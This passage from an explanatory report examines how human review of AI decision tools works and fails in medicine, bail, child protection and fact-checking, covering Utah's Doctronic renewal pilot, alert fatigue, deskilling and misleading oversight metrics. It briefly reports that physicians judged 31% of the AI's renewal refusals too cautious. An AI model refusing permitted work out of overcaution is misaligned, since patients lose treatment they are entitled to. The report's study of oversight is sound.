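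Several US states have stricter rules for health insurers. In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional can deny care as medically unnecessary. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. These rules restrict denials more than approvals, which makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

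### Testing what doctors are told about responsibility

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether messages about responsibility change how doctors use AI. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they randomly assigned 105 doctors in China to four groups. They excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96 for analysis, 24 per group. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases from a question bank for the national medical licensing exam and rated their confidence. They then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their answer if the diagnoses differed.

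ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the trial's registry entry, describes what each group was told:

| Group | Message about responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full | The doctor alone is responsible | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal | The doctor and the AI share responsibility equally | 0.496 | 0.383 |
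| Dynamic | A reminder to verify and reconsider when the doctor and the AI disagree | 0.717 | 0.040 |

The dynamic group got about one more case in ten right than the control group (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.043 to 0.207). Its confidence also matched its accuracy better. Telling doctors that they alone were responsible had no clear effect on either. Telling them that they shared responsibility with the AI made their confidence match their accuracy much less well. It may also have made their diagnoses less accurate, but that difference was not statistically significant.

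Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made doctors less careful, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. In their secondary results, the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their answers at similar rates, yet one group's final accuracy was much lower, which makes the explanation less certain. The dynamic message also told doctors to check their work, so a reminder that didn't mention responsibility might have worked just as well.

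The reported confidence gaps are so small that they seem to be differences between each doctor's average confidence and average accuracy. By that measure, a doctor who was 70% confident about every case and right about 70% of them would score perfectly, even if they couldn't tell which diagnoses were wrong.

The session took about ten minutes, nobody faced a real lawsuit, and the groups were small. The prompt would also do nothing when the doctor and the AI agreed on a wrong diagnosis, and in a busy clinic, doctors might learn to click through it. Still, a prompt at the point of disagreement is inexpensive, and the trial gives a hospital more reason to test one than to issue another statement that the doctor is fully responsible.

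### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has delegated more authority to AI than most places. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask Doctronic's chatbot to renew a prescription. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, explains that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but that Utah can waive its own rules for promising AI products. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

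The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change the dose. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs for long-term conditions. The list excludes controlled substances and includes vitamin D, antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinner apixaban.

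The patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. Doctronic then checks a national prescription network for a more recent dose. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, new illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for one at any time.

The agreement reduces human review in stages:

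| Phase | Patients | When a physician reviews the decision | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | Physician, on the AI's recommendation |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | AI |
| Three | Everyone later | Afterwards, for a monthly sample of 5–10% | AI |

Accounts of these numbers differ. Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, a much larger test. If the test covers only 250 patients in total and none suffers a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, a standard approximation for the upper 95% limit).

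The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and lets anyone the system harms seek the usual legal remedies. Fortune reports that the company has malpractice insurance covering the AI. But Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't settled whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because the question hasn't come before them.

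The state's licensing division has agreed not to pursue a "named prescriber", a clinician who relies on the AI and whose only part in a renewal is to have their name on it, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of someone who made no decision about it. The agreement protects these clinicians from professional discipline, but it includes no explicit protection from patients' lawsuits.

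### What has happened in the pilot

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's head told Perrone that members had learned of the pilot from the news.

The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce explained in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The board is only advisory, so it could object but not stop the pilot.

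The first results look reassuring, with some caveats. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

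The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second opinion could only raise it. No second physician reviewed the 91% of renewals that the first had approved, though one might have objected to some of them. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on information the AI had gathered. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew too cautious. Utah has since started an independent review.

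About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but said it did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. The state has since changed some of the rules. Its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list the removal of one drug, better access to health records and new terms to clarify liability.

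The pilot was still in phase one in August, so physicians were still approving every renewal. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, and it can be extended once, for up to a year. Utah has also approved pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). For Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of decisions before the first phase can end. Doctronic's contract lists physicians' rate of agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Its first-reviewer agreement rate of 91% would fall well short of Legion's threshold.

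### Should a named person always decide?

The American College of Physicians (2026) wants physicians to keep reviewing renewals in Utah unless independent evidence shows that the AI is safe without their review. It argues that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness or harmful side effect. A named decision-maker also gives the patient someone who must explain the decision. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, adds that software has no licence to lose and no professional duties, and worries that clinicians will stay liable while AI companies avoid equal accountability.

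These are good reasons to want a person to really decide, but a rule requiring human approval can easily produce only a signature. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, a doctor was formally responsible for every rejection but could not have considered most of them, so a law that required only a doctor's approval would have changed nothing.

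The College of Physicians also warns that clinicians place too much trust in AI recommendations. That weakens the case for relying on a physician's approval as the main safeguard. A nominal check may even be worse than none if it lets the company, which can improve the software, and the hospital, which can hire more staff, pass the blame to a clinician.

If physicians have two minutes for a six-minute check, the hospital could give them fewer cases rather than remove them from the decision. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment is better than requiring only a signature, which a reviewer can give without checking the case, but a regulator would need records of how long reviewers spent and how often they disagreed with the software. A reviewer who lacks the time or information to check a case should also be able to refuse it without penalty.

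When nobody will check each case, it is more honest to make the organisation that runs the system liable for its decisions and to name a person with the power to stop it. Utah could divide its list of drugs this way. An AI system could renew vitamin D prescriptions on its own, with the company liable for mistakes. A physician could keep deciding on apixaban, with enough time to look up the patient's latest kidney test, because the right dose can depend on kidney function and a mistake can cause a serious bleed.

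## Checking that human review still catches errors

A physician with enough time to check an AI system's apixaban renewals may catch most of its mistakes in the first month and far fewer a year later. If the system is rarely wrong, the physician stops expecting mistakes. The hospital may add cases to each shift, and the physician's skill may fade from lack of practice. New kinds of patients arrive, and the developer updates the software. A trial shows only how well review worked with the reviewers, patients and software at the time, so the hospital has to keep measuring what share of the system's mistakes its physicians catch.

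### Rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same problem among radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 breast specialists, where cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a test. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work but only 12% in the session, where half the cases were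 cancer. The test also differed from ordinary work in other ways, but radiologists would probably take more care with patients they believe to be real.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the usual explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something rare, which should also reduce false alarms. In the mammogram experiment, the false alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in ordinary work. Under the standard statistical model, a change in threshold large enough to explain the extra missed cancers would have cut the rate to about 10%. The gap between 20% and 10% could be chance, since there were only 50 healthy women, but the radiologists may also have been less attentive in ordinary work. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute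 most of the misses in an experiment with 60 people to inattention.

Feedback can affect whether people lean toward misses or false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people became less willing to report a rare target if they learned after each case whether they were right. Without feedback, they generally didn't, and in some sorting tasks they became more willing to report one, like the people who sorted galaxies in the experiment described earlier. A hospital therefore needs to measure both misses and false alarms.

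When a person checks an AI system, the rare targets are the system's mistakes. Suppose the system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and reviewers miss 16% of its mistakes, as in the laboratory, so 16 get through. If a better version is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases but reviewers now miss 30% of its mistakes, three get through. Patients are much safer with the better version, but a hospital that assumed its reviewers still missed 16% would expect 1.6 mistakes to get through, about half the true number.

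Human attention to an AI system may also fade within a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, about half of which used software that marks possible growths on the screen. In the first three procedures of the day, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 49.9% of patients with AI and 39.4% without it. The benefit disappeared in later procedures, when the rates were 39.9% with AI and 40.9% without it. The researchers suspect that doctors grew tired of the alerts, but did not report how often doctors ignored them.

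### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence that AI can erode doctors' own skills comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. In the second period, doctors regularly worked both with and without AI, depending on the date. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

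| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less focused when it is off.

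The last row of the table is hard to explain by lost skill alone. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about eight points, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had before they used it. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination was missing from the records of 37% of the patients examined without AI, so the researchers could not fully adjust for a change in who was examined. They also did not know how long doctors had spent looking.

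Chance could also explain the fall. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, including by 12 percentage points at one that started at 39.7%. After an unusually good three months, results tend to return to normal even if nobody loses any skill. About two thirds of the overall fall came from five of the 19 doctors. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, and these matter more for cancer risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* reasonably treats the study as an early signal.

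Later studies have not confirmed the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three periods. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Their remaining gain nearly disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors.

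The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. In addition, the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms and patients went to both kinds of room throughout. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analyzed 4,712 patients and found no decline in detection without AI over three years. But improvement from three years of practice could have hidden some loss.

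Trainees may be more at risk because they might never learn to work without AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an October 2026 review of five trials, says the priority for research is how using AI affects trainees' later performance without it.

A hospital can look for a loss of skill by having doctors do some of their work without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period. A department can do that many, but an individual doctor would usually take years.

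### The NHS feasibility study

A change in patients or equipment can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, even if their skill hasn't declined. An NHS feasibility study from March 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found such a change before the AI system affected anyone's care.

The researchers first ran Google's mammography AI on scans from 115,973 women at five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. They compared its decisions with the first human reader's and counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

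| | AI | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged for recall | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 9.3 | 7.5 |

As in the NHS arbitration study, both sensitivities are low because most of the 2,001 cancers were found later. The AI flagged a quarter of the women who later had interval cancers, but it marked the exact spot in only 58% of those it flagged.

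The small difference in specificity means the AI flagged about 1,000 more healthy women. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a specificity up to five percentage points lower than the first reader's. That is a loose standard for screening, because it would have allowed false alarms to rise from 4.8% of healthy women to 9.8%.

The AI did best with women attending for the first time. It flagged 7.1% of them, while the human reader flagged 11.8%, and it found slightly more cancers. On later visits, when human readers had earlier scans for comparison, the AI flagged more women than they did.

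The live phase ran from November 2023 to February 2024 at 12 sites belonging to two London services. The AI read scans from 9,266 women, usually within 20 minutes, but its results had no effect on their care. The researchers had set its threshold using the older scans. They wanted it to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. After about two weeks, it was flagging far more than that, so they raised the threshold at each service:

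| Women flagged | AI, old threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The new threshold met the target at the first service but not at the second. If the second service had used the original threshold for real decisions, the AI would have flagged about 500 more women in every 10,000 than the target allowed, and arbitrators would have had to review many of them.

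The system could still tell scans with cancer from healthy ones about as well as before, scoring 0.98 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But scans in 2023 were more likely to score above the old threshold. New mammography machines were probably one reason. Even among the older scans, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% for the machine it replaced. Human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women, and the mix of patients had changed.

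The two services had different machines, patients and readers, so no single threshold would have suited both. Moving the threshold corrected much of the shift because the AI still ranked the scans well. If the ranking had worsened, the researchers would probably have had to retrain the system.

They used the share of women flagged as a guide because they could not yet know which cleared women had cancer. It shows excess false alarms quickly but does not measure missed cancers. Human screening found only 73 cancers during the live phase, or about nine a week. The weekly number could easily range from four to 15 by chance alone, so a programme could not judge from a few weeks' results whether the AI had begun to miss more cancers.

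### From silent running to full use

A hospital can use a similar procedure for other AI systems. It begins with *silent running*, in which the system processes current cases but staff don't see the results. This step is important even for a system already in use elsewhere. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis warning model, already in clinical use, that scored only 0.63 in an independent test, not far above guessing.

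The hospital then sets a local threshold. If the system flags about 12% of patients, 1,000 cases are enough to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. The hospital should calculate the rate separately for each site and type of machine, since the overall average can look normal even when one scanner produces twice as many alarms. It should repeat the silent run after any major update to the scanner or the AI, ideally while the old version still handles real cases.

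Silent running can't show how people will react to the AI, because they never see its answers. The next step is therefore a limited launch at one site, with the existing human check still in place. Before the launch, the hospital should decide what would end it, such as a certain number of serious misses or a backlog of unreviewed cases.

After launch, the hospital can mix *seeded cases*, whose true answers it already knows, into the ordinary work. Many countries do this at airports, where software called Threat Image Projection adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one of these images learn immediately that it was fake, and those who miss too many must retrain.

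Seeding may also make people better at finding real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T with the 250 ordinary ones. In a second experiment with two different targets, students' detection of each target improved in proportion to how often it appeared in the extra displays. A hospital that seeded only obvious tumours might therefore do little to help reviewers find subtle ones.

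Evidence is mixed on whether seeding, or inserting known cases, helps reviewers find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier project tried seven ways to help people find such targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen. Seeding is therefore better justified as a way to measure human review than as a replacement for a second reader.

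A hospital can test whether people catch the AI's errors only if the seeded cases include some that the AI got wrong, with its wrong answer on the screen. Otherwise the hospital learns only how well people read scans. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers invented patient names and numbers and blocked the test cases from official reports, which took a lot of work. Each radiologist saw about eight of the 100 cases. A reviewer who caught eight out of eight seeded errors could still be missing three in ten over the long run, so the hospital should combine the results of many reviewers before drawing conclusions.

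### How many cleared cases to review

Seeded cases contain only the errors that someone thought to include. To find others, an independent reviewer who doesn't know the system's verdicts should check a random sample of real cases that it cleared. Misses are usually rare, so the sample needs to be large.

Suppose that one cleared case in 1,000 is a miss and that the reviewer recognises every miss. The chance that a review of 500 cases finds none is:

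0.999^500 = 0.61, or 61%

| Cases reviewed | Chance of finding no misses | Highest plausible miss rate if none found |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 6 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column divides three by the number of cases, the same calculation used for Utah's first 250 renewals. A hospital that reviews 500 cases and finds no misses can't rule out a miss rate of 0.6%, six times the assumed rate. If it clears 100,000 cases a year, the higher rate would mean 600 misses instead of 100.

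Reviewers will also overlook some misses. If they recognise only 70% of them, the chance of finding none in 500 cases rises to about 70%. The hospital would then need to review nearly 4,300 cases to have a 95% chance of finding one. It could collect these cases over several months, but would have to start again after any update that changed how the system works.

The hospital can find misses sooner by concentrating on the cleared cases with the highest risk scores. Suppose the top tenth of the scores contains half of the misses. The miss rate in that group is then five in 1,000, and a review of 500 of these cases has a 92% chance of finding at least one miss. The hospital should still review some low-scoring cases at random, because low-scoring cases include the AI's most confident errors.

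### Who can stop the system

A hospital also needs a named person who can stop the system. Gaube and colleagues describe several layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct an individual report, while developers watch for a gradual decline across many patients and a compliance officer makes sure the hospital meets its legal duties. Someone should receive all of their findings and have the power to act on them, including at night and on weekends.

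Stopping the AI is realistic only if the hospital has another way to do the work. If the hospital has dismissed its second readers, or they have lost the ability to work without AI, a shutdown could delay diagnoses and do more harm than a small fault in the AI would. The hospital should practise working without the system, which also helps staff maintain their skills.

### Measures that mislead

Agreement between reviewers and the AI can be high because the AI is usually right or because reviewers approve everything. The override rate, the share of the AI's answers that reviewers change, has the same problem. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and two reviewers each change 20 of its answers:

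| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 16 | 2 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones | 4 | 18 |
| Agreement with the AI | 98% | 98% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors left after review | 8 | 36 |

Reviewer A removes more than half of the errors, and Reviewer B nearly doubles them. To tell the two apart, the hospital needs to know which answers were right, from seeded cases or from what later happened to the patients. Other common measures have similar weaknesses:

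| Misleading measure | What it can hide | What to track instead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Reviewers approve everything | Share of seeded AI errors that reviewers correct |
| Override rate | Reviewers change right answers | Share of overrides that later evidence supports |
| Cases reviewed per day | Reviewers rush | Time per case, and seeded errors caught late in a shift |
| Average share of patients flagged | One scanner or patient group has changed | Share flagged for each site, scanner and patient group |
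| Number of reported incidents | Nobody has looked for misses | Misses in the random sample and during patient follow-up |

Results for small groups of patients take a long time to become reliable. The NHS researchers estimate that comparing an AI system with human readers in any one group would require 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. A single hospital may never see that many women from a small ethnic group, so hospitals using the same version of a system should pool their results.

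A sudden change in the override rate is still a useful warning. If overrides double after an update, the AI may have become worse, or reviewers may distrust the new version. The hospital can run both versions on the same seeded cases to see whether the AI's accuracy has changed. If its accuracy is the same, the overrides probably rose because of a change in the reviewers or the patients.

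## Applying the clinical evidence to courts, child protection and fact-checking

Breast screening provides strong evidence because it has a clear question, a later check on the truth, many similar cases and, in Europe, an independent second read. Other fields have only some of these advantages:

| | Clear question | Later check on the truth | Many similar cases | Independent second read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
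| Breast screening | Yes | Yes, within a few years | Yes | Yes, in Europe |
| Bail decisions | Yes, where the law sets one aim | Only for people whom judges release | Yes | No |
| Child protection calls | Partly | Mostly for families that get a visit | Yes | No, though supervisors review some decisions |
| Fact-checking | Usually | Yes, if the reference answers are right | Yes | Easy to arrange |

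Courts and child protection agencies also tend to use risk scores, which are simpler statistical tools than the AI systems that read scans.

### Averages across many fields

The analysis of 106 experiments that Emanuel and his co-authors relied on also covered tasks outside medicine. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 comparisons from experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in performance by the spread of the scores. On that scale, people with AI did 0.64 better on average than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of people alone and AI alone.

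The main exception was tasks that people did better than the AI. On those tasks, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but on tasks where the AI was better, it fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one experiment in the analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with it, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the software.

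Tasks that involve creating something, such as text or an image, were a weaker exception. The combination outperformed the better of the two by 0.19, but with only 34 comparisons the confidence interval included zero. On decisions the combination did 0.27 worse, and the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

The comparison is demanding because researchers learned which of the two was better only by running the experiment. An organisation that hasn't tested both can't simply choose the better one.

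In October 2026, the same researchers published an update that AI agents largely carried out (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced that gap to 0.20.

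Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the case for role separation in radiology. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments of this kind. But the newer experiments differed in many other ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of patterns they looked for, so they treat this result as a hypothesis.

### Judges who override risk scores

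After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. A risk score based on facts such as age and earlier arrests recommended release or detention, and judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

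The law in that city gives judges a single aim, which is to release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests to a minimum. But a defendant in jail can't miss court, so nobody finds out whether detention was necessary. Suppose a judge and a risk score would each release 800 of the same 1,000 defendants:

| | Defendants | Missed court or had a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 700 | 91 |
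| Only the judge would release | 100 | 29 |
| Only the score would release | 100 | Unknown |
| Neither would release | 100 | Unknown |

Of the 800 people the judge released, 120 (15%) missed court or had a new arrest. If none of the 100 people in the third row would have done so, the score's rate is 91 ÷ 800, or 11%. If all of them would have, its rate is 191 ÷ 800, or 24%. The score does better than the judge only if fewer than 29 of them would have. With the real data, these best-case and worst-case assumptions put the share of judges who did worse than the score anywhere from 0% to 98%. Any claim about whether judges or algorithms decide better therefore depends on how the researchers estimated the outcomes in the third row.

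Angelova and colleagues relied on the fact that the court assigns judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place, so judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone whose score is below a given level, and their results show roughly what would happen if the court released that whole group. The researchers extrapolated from these judges to a release rate of 100%, then compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate so that a lenient judge wouldn't look unskilled just for releasing more people.

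By this measure, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues kept that 90% figure in the *Review of Economic Studies* version. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release against the score's recommendation.

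The best judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about another defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime.

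The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones, so courts could not use them to let only those judges override the score. The judges also usually decided quickly, from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the study provides little evidence about judges with time to question a defendant. The method also needs a single, measurable aim. At sentencing, judges may weigh punishment and rehabilitation as well as risk, so a judge who departs from a risk score may just be pursuing a different aim.

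Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than the information in it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation. Recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, even though, as McKay notes in *Who decides?* (2025), the risk predictions had not changed. In Albright's interpretation, a recommendation protects the judge from blame if the defendant commits a crime. Elections also seem to affect whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before re-election, with little change in misconduct.

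### Call screeners who had the right records

People who answer child protection hotlines decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing these call screeners a score from 1 to 20. It used public records to predict whether a child would end up in care or someone would report the family again. If the predicted risk of care was 18 or more, the display labelled the investigation mandatory, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

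The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of real information, such as a family's earlier contact with the child welfare system, so some of the scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. Screeners showed some resistance to the errors. They investigated 57% of the cases that were wrongly given a mandatory label, which was below the 66% for all cases with that label but above the roughly 45% for cases overall.

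They coped better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been justified, because after a visit, social workers offered services to more than half of the families with underestimated scores in that range, compared with 15% of the other families they visited.

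The screeners could do this because they had information the fault had not affected. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's correct records in the county's own system. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records. An overseer who saw only a score and a summary from the same faulty database could not have noticed the fault. It is also unclear whether screeners who started after 2016 would do as well.

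However, a screener who catches an error and one who ignores the score can look the same in these data. Among families who should have had a mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share no matter how low the displayed score was. They may have spotted the errors, or they may have judged these cases from the call and the records without paying much attention to the score. They weren't ignoring the tool entirely, because they investigated 58% of such families before it was introduced and 71% afterwards.

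The study also has the same gap as the bail data. Social workers visited only the families that screeners had chosen to investigate, so nobody knows how many of the others needed help. Later reports about the same children can reveal some of the families that screeners were wrong not to investigate, but only if someone calls again.

### Dividing the work of fact-checking

Fact-checking is closer to screening, since researchers can give many people the same statements and already know the answers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used fact-checking to develop a way of choosing a human-AI arrangement without trying every possibility.

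The method needs one curve from an experiment, showing how often people are right after seeing each probability the AI gives. If the AI's probabilities are reliable, its own accuracy can be calculated from them. For example, when it gives statements a 90% chance of being true, it will be right 90% of the time by answering "true". The AI should decide alone wherever its accuracy is above the curve, and people should decide the rest.

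In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each checked 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could search the web and were shown GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%). When GPT-4o's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, but when it was confident, they did worse than if they had copied its answer. Their accuracy across the range of estimates implied that people should decide only the statements GPT-4o rated between 33% and 69% likely to be true.

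The researchers used the curve to predict the results of several arrangements, then tested them that September on new participants:

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, without GPT-4o | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, with GPT-4o's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o if confident; otherwise people without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o if confident; otherwise people with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

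Dividing the statements helped, but showing people GPT-4o's probability for the uncertain ones added almost nothing. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which wasn't quite true. Statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also easier for people, which probably explains why people without GPT-4o did better than predicted.

The participants' main mistake was trusting their own judgment too much. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues instead gave the AI too little weight, so training that helps one group might not help the other.

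A newer model leaves much less for people to do. The researchers calculated that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would be right 86.4% of the time alone and 86.7% with the best division of work, which would send people 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%. They did not run a new experiment but assumed that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. The 0.3-point gain from involving people is also smaller than the uncertainty in the reference answers. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous reference answer.

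### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

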